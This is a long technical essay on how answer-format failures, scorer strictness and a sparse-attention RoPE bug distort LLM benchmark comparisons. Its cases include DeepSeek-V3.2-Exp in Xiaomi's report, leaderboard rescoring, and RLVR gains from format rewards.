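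The simplest tasks hide one needle. In the multi-key tasks, the text also contains needles with other keywords, and the model must return only the number that belongs to the right keyword. In the hardest versions, these distractors make up the whole haystack. In the multi-value task, one keyword has four numbers, and the model must return all of them. In the multi-query task, the model must return the numbers of four different keywords.

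The scorer checks which of the expected strings appear in the output. If the answer is 4827193, the outputs "4827193" and "The number is 4827193, as the text states" both count. A model that finds three of four numbers gets 75% of the credit, and extra text after the answer doesn't lower the score. The scorer rejects "4,827,193" because the commas break up the string. But it would pass a model that listed every number in a multi-key text, even if the model hadn't matched the right one to its keyword.

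String matching gives a model no credit if it never states the number. Hsieh and colleagues therefore end the prompt with the opening words of the answer, to keep models from refusing or writing an explanation. For the keyword "long-context", the prompt ends with "The special magic number for long-context mentioned in the provided text is". For a base model, this turns the question into an unfinished sentence that a number would naturally complete. RULER's needle tasks contain no solved examples, and the opening words largely do what solved examples do in other tests.

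The prompts weren't the same for every model. GPT-4's prompt also included an instruction to answer directly, without an explanation. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they did only preliminary checks of how sensitive the scores are to the prompt.

An earlier case shows how much an answer's opening words can matter. Anthropic's Claude 2.1, released in 2023, could take in 200,000 tokens but did poorly when the answer depended on one sentence hidden in a long document. Willison (2023), a programmer and blogger, reported that Anthropic started the model's answer with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", which raised the score on Anthropic's test from 27% to 98%.

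Claude 2.1 was a post-trained model, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes it as reluctant to answer from a single sentence, especially one that seemed out of place in the document. This was probably not a format problem in the narrow sense, because a scorer can parse a refusal. The added words may also have helped with the search, since they make the model quote the relevant passage before answering. The 71-point rise shows that a needle score can greatly understate what a model can find, but it doesn't show how much a base model would gain.

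### Solved examples in long prompts

Needle tests are popular for base models partly because many other long-text benchmarks require a model to follow instructions. Recent papers still use them. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) compares model designs with 3 billion parameters on three of RULER's needle tasks, and reports that a standard transformer with full attention did far better than the others, including the paper's own design. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) runs RULER at lengths of 4,096, 16,384 and 32,768 tokens. If a prompt is too long for a model, the test cuts it to fit. This may remove the needle, so a low score at that length can reflect the missing text.

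Running the same task at several prompt lengths gives a partial check for format failures. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 96.5% on RULER's 13 tasks at about 4,000 tokens and 66.6% at about 128,000. The model could evidently produce the required format with a short prompt, so the drop must come from using the long text less well or from following the format less reliably as the prompt grows.

Hsieh and colleagues observed a related problem in Yi-34B-200K. They list this model as post-trained but gave it the same prompt layout as base models. In another RULER task, the model must find the ten most common words in a long list, and the prompt begins with one solved example. At 128,000 tokens, over 80% of the model's outputs were a string copied from that example, which never happened with short prompts. Without the example, the model copied the beginning of the prompt instead.

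Such an output can have the right form and still be wrong, so it isn't a format failure, and changing the scorer wouldn't fix it. It also complicates the idea that examples lose their influence with distance, because here the model relied too much on an example that was as far from the question as possible.

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses solved examples more systematically. It is a set of long-text tasks in seven categories, with inputs of up to about 128,000 tokens, and is designed partly to work for base models. Without examples, models, especially base models, answered in inconsistent formats, and some gave a long answer where the task required a short one. Yen and colleagues therefore put two solved examples in most prompts, and they report that both base and instruction-tuned models benefited significantly.

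For questions about long documents and for summaries, HELMET replaces the document in each example with a short placeholder, because two complete examples would take up much of the context window. The examples then show what an answer looks like, but not how to get it from a document.

HELMET doesn't add these examples to the needle tasks it borrows from RULER. It keeps RULER's original prompts, so a base model's score on those tasks still depends on the opening words. HELMET scores the tasks by checking whether the correct answer appears in the output.

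Some of HELMET's other tasks have stricter output requirements. In one, the model must put the number of a supporting passage after each sentence of its answer, and the score combines answer quality and citation quality. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 36.3 to 2.9 on this task as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while its recall score only fell from 100 to 95.2. A version of GPT-4o only fell from 45.4 to 44.3 on the citation task. Llama may have lost track of the citation format or of which passage supported which claim, but the combined score doesn't show which.

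### The same mistake under two scorers

The table compares the effects of format errors in a search/replace repair and in a needle test, assuming the repair program requires an exact match.

| Departure | Search/replace edit | String match |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation comes before the answer | Harmless if the program can still find the edit | Harmless |
| The model runs on into a new question | A second edit may spoil or block the first | Harmless |
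| One character is wrong | No change to the code if the error is in the search text | That number counts as missing |
| The length limit cuts off the end | The last edit is incomplete and unusable | Numbers already written still count |
| One of four required parts is missing | The tests usually fail, for a score of 0 | 75% of the credit |

A very low needle-in-a-haystack score on short texts is hard to attribute to format alone when the prompt supplies the opening words of the answer, although it is still worth checking the outputs for refusals and oddly written numbers. A very low SWE-Bench score can have causes ranging from being unable to fix the code to miscounting spaces. The number of edits that applied successfully narrows this down considerably, and the scoring program has to determine it anyway.

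## One case examined: DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base in Xiaomi's comparison

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, which the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi published in January 2026, compares the company's MiMo-V2-Flash-Base with three larger base models: Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Base and two from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, V3.1-Base and V3.2-Exp-Base. The comparison includes both kinds of test, and V3.2-Exp had odd results in each. On SWE-Bench, it scored less than half as much as V3.1, its close predecessor. Xiaomi marked the score with an asterisk and explained it in one line under the table.

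### Two asterisks with different meanings

For SWE-Bench, Xiaomi used the repair step of Agentless with three solved examples. The needle test, NIAH-Multi, comes from RULER. The scores in the table are percentages, and the asterisks are Xiaomi's.

| Test | MiMo-V2-Flash | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench, 3 examples | 30.8 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 9.4* |
| NIAH-Multi, 32K tokens | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 85.6* |
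| NIAH-Multi, 64K tokens | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 85.9* |
| NIAH-Multi, 128K tokens | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 94.3* |

For the SWE-Bench score, the caption states that the model "does not follow the format of few-shot examples". For the needle scores, it says only that the model "may fail to follow the prompt". It doesn't mention examples there, perhaps because RULER's needle tasks normally have none.

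Xiaomi doesn't report how often outputs were malformed in either test, show sample outputs, or explain when a score gets an asterisk. Readers can't tell whether nearly all of the SWE-Bench outputs were malformed or only half, or whether anyone checked the outputs behind the unmarked scores. Xiaomi doesn't emphasize the 9.4 score, though, and its discussion of SWE-Bench compares MiMo only with Kimi-K2.

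V3.1 is a useful reference point because the two DeepSeek models are so similar. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained a base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, on about 946 billion more tokens. The mix of text was the same as in V3.1-Terminus's long-context training, and the only change to the architecture was a form of attention that needs less compute. The two models differ by 15.4 points on SWE-Bench, but by no more than 3.3 on the 28 other benchmarks in Xiaomi's main table. On LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, which test code writing, they differ by 0.1.

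A gap like this has three possible explanations: format failure, a serving error, or a capability gap. A serving error is a fault in the software that runs a model, which lowers its scores even though its weights are sound. A capability gap is a difference in the skill the test is meant to measure, and it remains after accounting for format. A serving error deserves serious attention here because engineers found one in the public code for V3.2-Exp.

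### The fault in DeepSeek's inference code

In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every token before it, which is expensive in a long text. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the new design in V3.2-Exp, adds a small component called the lightning indexer. For the token at position *t*, the indexer gives each earlier token, at position *s*, a relevance score:

*I*(*t*, *s*) = Σⱼ *w*(*t*, *j*) · ReLU( *q*(*t*, *j*) · *k*(*s*) )

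The model computes the vector *k* from the earlier token, and the vectors *q* and weights *w* from the current one. The sum runs over the indexer's heads *j*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. That is every token in a 2,000-token prompt, about 6% of the tokens in a 32K prompt, and about 1.6% in a 128K prompt.

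The vectors must also encode each token's position in the text. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) does this by treating the numbers in a vector as pairs and rotating each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with some pairs rotating faster than others. A program can pair neighbouring numbers (the interleaved layout) or pair each number in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half (the non-interleaved layout). In V3.2-Exp, the main attention needs the interleaved layout and the indexer needs the non-interleaved one, but DeepSeek's demonstration code used the interleaved layout for both.

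A toy example shows the damage this can do. Each vector has four numbers, the first pair rotates by 1 radian per token and the second by 0.0001, and *q* and *k* are both (0, 1, 0, 0) before rotation. In the non-interleaved layout, the second number belongs to the slow pair, so for a token 3,000 positions back the vectors are 0.3 radians apart and their dot product is cos 0.3, or 0.96. In the interleaved layout, the same number belongs to the fast pair, so the angle is 3,000 radians and the dot product is −0.98, which ReLU turns into 0. The main attention may therefore skip a highly relevant token.

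DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running models, supported it immediately, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) and a post by vLLM. The vLLM team was still checking its accuracy against DeepSeek's official results. It had matched them only on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using an earlier version of the weights. On 17 November, DeepSeek added a notice to the model card saying it had found and corrected the layout error, which could have degraded the model's performance.

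The size of the effect comes from engineers at the Chinese company Baidu, who had put the model into service on 8 October. Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *Why DeepSeek‑V3.2‑Exp Lost Performance* gives these scores for the post-trained models:

| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp before the fix | V3.2-Exp after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with a simple agent | 59.2 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
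| RULER multi-key needle task, 128K tokens | 81.25% | 12.5% | 100% |

The engineers saw the low scores with both SGLang and vLLM, and changing settings such as the sampling temperature didn't help. The fix took about a dozen lines of code and didn't change the weights. The needle percentages are consistent with a test of only 16 questions, with 13 correct answers for V3.1-Terminus, 2 for the new model before the fix and 16 after it. If so, the new model's lead over V3.1-Terminus is three questions, but its recovery from 2 to 16 is far too large to be luck.

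SGLang's development records support Baidu's account. They include patch 13495, whose title describes a fix for accuracy problems caused by incorrect use of RoPE. At about the same time, the developer hlu1 (2025), in *[Deepseek V3.2] Change indexer weights_proj to fp32* also changed the indexer to store some of its weights at higher numerical precision, following the same update by DeepSeek. If Baidu also adopted that change, its gains may not come from the layout alone.

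Neither DeepSeek's notice nor Baidu's article ties the fault to Xiaomi's figures. Xiaomi doesn't mention the fault when it discusses its base-model results, and it doesn't say what software ran those tests or when. Its report appeared about two months after the fix, but the runs could be older. Even runs made after the fix could have been affected, because the fault came back in at least one program. rjg-lyh (2026), in *[bugfix][accuracy] Fix ds indexer accuracy problem caused by k rope* describes how a later edit to the version of vLLM for Huawei's Ascend chips accidentally removed the corrected line. This was repaired on 18 March 2026.

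### How well each explanation fits

Near-equal scores on short benchmarks provide almost no evidence about whether Xiaomi's software had this fault. When a prompt has fewer than 2,048 tokens, the indexer keeps every token, however badly it ranks them. According to SGLang's documentation page *DeepSeek V3 2*, the program reads such prompts with standard attention instead of sparse attention. Eight solved GSM8K problems normally fit within that limit. vLLM's early checks could have missed such a fault for the same reason.

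In SWE-Bench, by contrast, the three example repairs, new issue and source files almost certainly take up many times 2,048 tokens, more than any other test in Xiaomi's main table. The one large gap between the two DeepSeek models therefore appears where the indexer has the most to discard. A faulty indexer would produce this gap, but so would a sound one if sparse attention were worse at this task.

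A serving error could also be the cause of the format failures. The model has to copy both the edit markers and certain lines from the prompt. If the indexer ranks those tokens too low, the main attention leaves them out and the edit comes out malformed. Xiaomi's caption would then describe the outputs correctly, but the cause would be the serving software. Because the indexer makes a new selection for every token the model writes, the model would miss the examples only some of the time, and some edits would still come out right.

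The needle scores are evidence against the fault as the explanation. A bad ranking should do more harm as a text grows, because more tokens compete for the same 2,048 places, but V3.2-Exp's scores rose from 85.6% at 32K to 94.3% at 128K. That rise is better evidence than the gap between its 128K score and the 12.5% Baidu measured at that length with the fault present. The two 128K scores aren't directly comparable, because Baidu used RULER's hardest multi-key task and Xiaomi doesn't say which of the multi-needle tasks it ran.

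A real weakness at finding facts fits the rise just as poorly, since it should also be most visible in the longest text. A model that finds 94% of the needles in 128K tokens can presumably find them in 32K, so it more likely lost points at 32K because of how it answered. Suppose each question asked for four numbers and the model sometimes stopped after one. It would need to do this on only 19% of the questions to score 85.6%. But this doesn't explain why the model would stop early more often in shorter texts, so Xiaomi's "may" seems about right.

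The best evidence against a large capability gap on SWE-Bench comes from the post-trained models. DeepSeek deliberately matched the training of V3.2-Exp to that of V3.1-Terminus, and its model card lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 67.8 for V3.2-Exp and 68.4 for V3.1-Terminus. If the base model had lost more than half of its predecessor's skill at repairing code, post-training would have had to restore nearly all of it. That is possible but unlikely, and the similar scores on shorter coding tests make it even less likely.

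Format failure is therefore the best-supported immediate cause of the 9.4, mainly because Xiaomi reports it directly. Why the format failed remains unclear. The cause could be the RoPE fault or sparse attention working as designed. The extra 946 billion tokens of training may instead have changed the model's behaviour, in which case neither the software nor the attention mechanism caused the failure. The needle scores also point to format failure, though the evidence there is weaker.

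### The "intrinsic disadvantage" on GSM-Infinite

Xiaomi bases its one strong conclusion about V3.2-Exp on scores without an asterisk, which come from the hard version of GSM-Infinite. This benchmark consists of arithmetic word problems surrounded by irrelevant text, and Xiaomi ran it with five solved examples.

| Model | 16K tokens | 32K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 50.4 | 45.2 | 32.6 | 25.7 |
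| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.5 | 38.8 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 37.7 | 33.7 | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.6 | 26.1 | 16.0 | 8.8 |

The report notes that V3.2-Exp, a sparse-attention model, loses much of its score on the two longest prompts, and infers "an intrinsic disadvantage in long-context reasoning with noisy inputs". It then presents the results as strong support for Xiaomi's own design, which uses full attention in some layers and a 128-token window in the others.

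These scores are fairly weak evidence. V3.2-Exp lost 24.7 points between 16K and 128K, and V3.1 lost 12.8. V3.2-Exp's decline was 11.9 points larger, but 8.9 of those points come from its higher score at 16K and only 3.0 from its lower score at 128K. Xiaomi doesn't give the number of questions. With 500 at each length, the standard error of the difference at 128K would be about 2.8 points, so a gap of 3.0 could easily be chance. Kimi-K2, which uses full attention, lost 25.8 points and finished far below the other models, so a steep decline is evidently not unique to sparse attention.

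Format may also have affected the score. Two other results for the same model, one of them in the same table, carry a warning about its outputs. If V3.2-Exp failed to follow the format of the five examples more often as the prompt grew, its score would fall this way even if its reasoning were no worse. This score has no warning asterisk, which may mean that Xiaomi checked and found nothing wrong, that the scorer was lenient enough for format not to matter, or that nobody checked.

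A serving error would also make scores fall with length, so the GSM-Infinite results fit the RoPE fault better than the needle test results do. The scores at 16K are harder to reconcile with that fault. At that length the indexer already discards seven-eighths of the prompt, yet V3.2-Exp still beat V3.1 by 8.9 points, which should not happen if the indexer is badly broken. It also should not happen if the model can't follow examples in long prompts, although a number at the end of a solution is much easier to imitate than a search/replace edit. Xiaomi may also have run the benchmarks at different times on different versions of the software, in which case one explanation need not cover all the results.

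Sparse attention may well hurt performance at 64K tokens and beyond. To call that loss intrinsic, Xiaomi would have had to rule out both the fault and a change in format, and the report shows no sign of either check.

DeepSeek's own evidence on the base model is also indirect. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which came out a month before Xiaomi's report, cites two outside evaluations to conclude that the base checkpoint of V3.2-Exp "does not regress on long context tasks". V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and also did better on Fiction.liveBench, which asks about long stories. But both evaluations tested the post-trained model rather than the base checkpoint, and the AA-LCR result was for its reasoning mode.

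*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) tests the base model directly, under the name V3.2-Base. DeepSeek ran it in its own framework with the same settings as two newer base models. V3.2-Base scored 91.1 on GSM8K and 87.8 on MMLU, the same as in Xiaomi's table, and 87.6 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, compared with 88.7 in Xiaomi's table. So Xiaomi's handling of short prompts seems sound. The only long-text benchmark in DeepSeek's comparison is LongBench-V2, which asks multiple-choice questions about long documents. With one example in the prompt, V3.2-Base scored 40.2, V4-Flash-Base 44.7 and V4-Pro-Base 51.5.

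That comparison leaves out V3.1-Base, so it can't show whether the switch to sparse attention lowered scores. The V4 models also use a lightning indexer in many of their layers, so the approach is compatible with better long-text scores, though their training differs in many other ways. DeepSeek's table has no SWE-Bench, needle or GSM-Infinite scores for V3.2-Base to check Xiaomi's against.

### Logs and reruns that would settle it

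Xiaomi could answer much of this from its files. The most useful items are the raw outputs, the number of SWE-Bench edits that applied, and the name and exact version of the software that ran the model. A version with the corrected indexer would rule out the known fault. Anyone with enough hardware could do the reruns, since DeepSeek has published the weights. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation alone were true.

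| Check | Format failure | Serving error | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the SWE-Bench edits that applied | Far fewer than for V3.1 | Probably fewer than for V3.1 | About as many as for V3.1 |
| Read the needle outputs that scored badly | Right numbers in an unexpected form, or an answer that stops early | Wrong or missing numbers | Wrong or missing numbers |
| Repeat the tests on corrected software | Same scores | Higher scores | Same scores |
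| Set small repairs in prompts under 2,048 tokens | Edits still malformed | Edits normal | Edits apply but fail the tests, unless the weakness is limited to long prompts |

The short repairs are the most informative of these checks because, at that length, even a faulty indexer can't exclude an example. If V3.2-Exp still wrote malformed edits while V3.1 wrote good ones, the cause would have to be what the model learned during its extra training.

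If the edits failed only in long prompts, even on corrected software, there would be reason to suspect sparse attention itself. SGLang has a setting that raises the 2,048-token threshold so that the model reads longer prompts with standard attention, possibly with slightly lower accuracy. This bypasses sparse attention only partly, because the indexer would still run while the model wrote its answer. But if the edits became usable when the model read the whole prompt with standard attention, sparse selection would probably be the reason it had failed to follow the examples.

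## How format failures distort comparisons between models

A format failure usually lowers a model's score, so a comparison tends to underrate the model that writes fewer of its answers in the required form. If two models both write 80% of their answers in that form, strict scoring shrinks the gap between them by about a fifth but doesn't change their order. If the rates differ, the order can change, and which model has the lower rate depends on the kind of comparison.

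### Base models against each other

Xiaomi reports SWE-Bench scores of 30.8 for MiMo-V2-Flash-Base and 28.2 for Kimi-K2-Base. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of MiMo's edits were well formed and 85% of Kimi's. If the malformed edits would have been right as often as the others, dividing each score by the model's share of well-formed edits gives 32.4 for MiMo and 33.2 for Kimi, which reverses the ranking. With MiMo at 95%, any share below about 87% for Kimi would reverse it. Such a difference is plausible, since Claude 2 and GPT-4 differed by 34 points in how often their patches applied in the first SWE-bench tests.

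Hugging Face has had to correct its public Open LLM Leaderboard for format failures. In 2023 it added DROP, a test in which models read a passage and then count, sort or calculate. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, and the scores bore little relation to the same models' scores on other tests. Hugging Face's post *Open LLM Leaderboard* traces the problem to how the evaluation program decided where answers ended and how it read them.

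The program used a full stop as the stop string, so a model that had picked up the prompt's pattern gave its answer, left a blank line and wrote the first sentence of another passage before being cut off. In the discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user gave the example of Mistral 7B, which correctly answered 10 and then started writing about a New Orleans basketball team.

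DROP's scorer compares the words in the output with the words in the answer key. It converted the key to 10.0, but a line break after the model's 10 prevented the same conversion there, so the two didn't match. Even with that fixed, the extra words in the output would have kept the score low. In a similar example from Hugging Face, the scorer counts seven different words in the output, so one match would give a precision of 1/7, a recall of 1, and an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.25 instead of 1. Better models lost points because they imitated the prompt. The output also ended at the first full stop, which cut 12.25 to 12, and no model got a single decimal answer right.

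When Hugging Face cut the stored outputs at the first line break instead, the DROP scores agreed well with the models' other results. A full repair would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, so Hugging Face removed the test. It did not report before-and-after ranks.

The Open LLM Leaderboard's mathematics test used 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH, with five solved examples. Models had to end with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that rescoring all 3,751 models with Math-Verify, a more tolerant program, raised the average score by 4.66 points, or about 61 problems.

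The rise was very uneven, so it changed the rankings. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in `\boxed{}`. The top 20 in mathematics changed heavily, with Nvidia's AceMath models moving to the top and Qwen derivatives taking most of the places just below. The top four in the overall ranking kept their places, but many other models moved, some up by 200 places or more.

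Not all of this was format failure in the sense used here. Math-Verify also treats 1/3 and 0.333333 as the same number, and it can parse sets and matrices, which the old program couldn't. Hugging Face thinks sets and matrices account for the especially large gains in algebra. The leaderboard also mixed base and post-trained models, so the changes in rank don't show how base models alone would have moved.

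### A base model against its post-trained version

Without solved examples, a post-trained model usually has the advantage, because it has learned to follow an instruction about format and the base model hasn't. With solved examples, the comparison can instead favor the base model. SandInTheDunes's *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* reports a large discrepancy in mathematics between base and post-trained Qwen models on the same leaderboard. The maintainers replied that the post-trained models gave good answers but didn't use the form shown in the examples.

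At the time they kept the penalty, arguing that users need models that can follow examples. That ability is reasonable to test, but a column labelled as mathematics then measures both mathematics and following examples, and a reader can't tell which one a model lacks.

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found a much larger reversal using prompts without solved examples. Llama 3 70B scored 90.82% on GSM8K as a base model and 58.15% after instruction tuning, a difference of 32.67 percentage points (written as 32.67% in the paper). The scores are Pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right.

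| Model | Base, no examples | Post-trained, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Post-trained, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 | 69.90 | 97.12 | 95.83 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

These gaps probably have little to do with arithmetic ability. Without examples, the post-trained Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, scored 17 points below a post-trained Qwen model with 0.6 billion. With eight examples, its score rose to 95.83%, so it could solve most of the problems it had missed.

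The way answers were extracted is one likely cause. The post-trained models had to put their answers in JSON, a structured data format, and a program repaired small errors in it. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then extracted the answer from their text. Munjal and colleagues also made the base models begin each attempt with a different token, but sampled from the post-trained models at a temperature of 0.05, which makes their 20 attempts nearly identical. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, but only a 10% chance if every attempt is the same. Nobody has rerun the GSM8K comparison with the same extraction and sampling for both kinds of model, so the contribution of each is unknown.

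Munjal and colleagues scored MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, with two programs, which provides a partial check. The base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points with the standard program but by only 0.8 with Math-Verify. Kimi-K2's base model went from 0.4 points behind to 0.4 ahead. However, a post-trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters led its base model by 38.2 points with one program and still led by 30.6 with the other.

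Smaller differences in favour of base models turn up even when both versions get the same examples. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, compared 18 pairs on 21 standard language tasks, and the base model scored higher in nine of them. They also built models in between by moving the base model's weights *W*_B part of the way towards the post-trained weights *W*_I:

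*W*(λ) = *W*_B + λ(*W*_I − *W*_B)

Here λ = 0 is the base model and λ = 1 the post-trained one. When λ was varied in steps of one-eighth, the best score was never at λ = 1, and for 17 of the 18 pairs an intermediate model scored higher than both the base and post-trained models. For Llama 3 8B, for example, the model halfway between the two scored 61.9, compared with 59.4 for the base model and 58.3 for the post-trained one. The models that did best on these tasks were generally worse than the fully post-trained ones at answering open-ended requests.

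Format can explain only part of this. İrsoy and colleagues note that a chatty answer is harder to parse, but they scored multiple-choice tasks by likelihood, which doesn't require parsing an answer. They also kept the highest score when they had several ways to test a model on a dataset. Some of the loss may therefore be real, such as a loss of knowledge from pre-training or of the ability to learn from examples.

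### The same model before and after training

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself usually exaggerates the gain. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model earns a reward only if its answer is in the format the program can read, so it learns that format along with anything else. If the test requires the same format, the starting model's score is too low, and learning the format counts as progress.

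In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RLVR papers and found that most reported baselines (scores before training) well below those in official releases or standardized tests. In several cases, the trained model's score was lower than the starting model's score in a better test. They attribute the low baselines to causes including format, answer parsing, sampling settings and length limits.

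One of the seven is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them deliberately useless. It reported a baseline of 49.4% on MATH-500. Two other papers on reinforcement learning, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, reported 64.8% and 63.6% for the same model, and the standardized tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) gave 64.3%. The table shows the gains recalculated with 64.3% as the baseline.

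| What earned a reward | Reported gain | Score after training | Difference from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 | +14.2 |
| Chance, for half of the answers | 21.4 | 70.8 | +6.5 |
| Any answer with something in `\boxed{}` | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

With the higher baseline, the gain from correct rewards is half as large and the gain from rewarding format is gone. The last column assumes that the trained models would have scored the same in the better test. The better test might have raised their scores too, but Chandak and his co-authors compared published figures and didn't rerun the trained models. Still, the baseline was clearly easy to raise. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points.

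Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post from May 2025, reported a gain of 19.8 points from rewarding format alone and 24.6 points from rewarding correct answers. The paper that followed in June reported gains of 13.8 and 29.1 points, so the gain from format alone fell from 80% to 47% of the gain from correct answers.

Even the lower figure doesn't measure the effect of format alone, since random rewards, which ignore format, produced a larger gain. Shao and colleagues found that training also changed how the model reasoned. Before training, it wrote its reasoning as Python code in 65% of answers, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. If those accuracies stayed fixed, raising the share of answers using code to 90% would add about 8 points, which is a good part of the gain but far from all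 of it.

The rest of the explanation is disputed. A later version of the paper by Shao and colleagues points to clipping, which limits how far each training step can change the model and can strengthen behaviors the model already has. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares this with two other explanations. The first is that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The second is that clipping has too little effect to matter and the starting model's strength explains the gains.

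Lyu (2026) measured this distortion more directly in *Same Answer, New Box* by using released models and changing only the extractor. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, none of which test the mathematics that the models had trained on. The average gain from RLVR was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code, but 4.0 points on the same outputs with an extractor that accepted an answer either in `\boxed{}` or stated in the text. The other 18.5 points, or 82% of the original gain, came from where the models wrote their answers.

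The base models typically wrote something like "The correct answer is B", while the trained models put the B in a box. Among outputs with a readable answer, 26.6% of those from the base models and 58.3% of those from the trained models contained a box. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the gain was 30.6 points with two extractors that read only the box, but 1.0 point with one that also looked for letters in the text. With an extractor that looked for a line beginning "Answer:", there was a loss of 1.8 points. Lyu also replaced the new extractor with language models that read a sample of the answers, and the format share was then 77%.

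The 82% figure covers four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. It doesn't estimate how much published gains are inflated, because Lyu chose the prompts and used some extractors on tests where their developers don't use them. For a pair with 32 billion parameters, trained by another method, the format share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model in that pair already boxed nearly every answer when asked to.

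There is also good evidence that some gains are real. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, Lyu found a box in 96% to 97% of the readable answers both before and after training, and the format gain was close to zero for extractors that read only the box. When Shao and his co-authors tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Their OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern more widely. The odd rewards worked mainly when the model could already do the task, while ordinary reinforcement learning kept working on harder tasks.

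Hochlehnert and colleagues are less optimistic about the gains. In their standardized tests, reinforcement learning added little to models already trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. It helped base models more, but they often still performed worse than instruction-tuned versions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from written solutions, gave steadier improvements.

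Training can also make a model follow the expected answer format less often, which hides progress or creates a false loss. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several models to reason in Greek. The starting models were their developers' finished releases, not strictly base models. On a commonsense test, all 12 fine-tuned versions did worse than the model they started from, by 3.0 points. When the models had to answer the same 300 questions with only a letter, the deficit became a lead of 1.7 points.

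A 1.7-point lead on 300 questions is only about five answers, so it means little, but the earlier loss evidently came from how the models answered. The letter-only prompt doesn't suit every test. On logic problems, it lowered the starting model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, presumably because it left the model no room to work through the problem.

### Checkpoints and the choice of training data

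When a developer compares checkpoints, either one may have the lower format rate, and format rates can change from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose that early in training, a small model trained on dataset A writes 60% of its answers in the right form and gets 30% of those right, so it scores 18%. A model trained on dataset B writes only 40% in the right form but gets 40% of those right, so it scores 16%. The developer picks A. Later both models reach a format rate of 95%, and if their accuracy on well-formed answers hasn't changed, B leads by 38% to 28.5%.

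The same effect can make a single training run look misleadingly good or bad. If a model's accuracy on correctly formatted answers stays at 40% while its format rate rises from 50% to 90%, its score will climb from 20% to 36%, and the rise will look like learning. This is one reason Luan and colleagues designed BOSE, a test method to steady the scores of base models during pre-training.

In one documented case, noise misled researchers choosing fine-tuning data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos thought their training data was holding back their Greek models, so they spent several weeks building five more versions of it. None helped. They then trained one model three times on identical data, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples.

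| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

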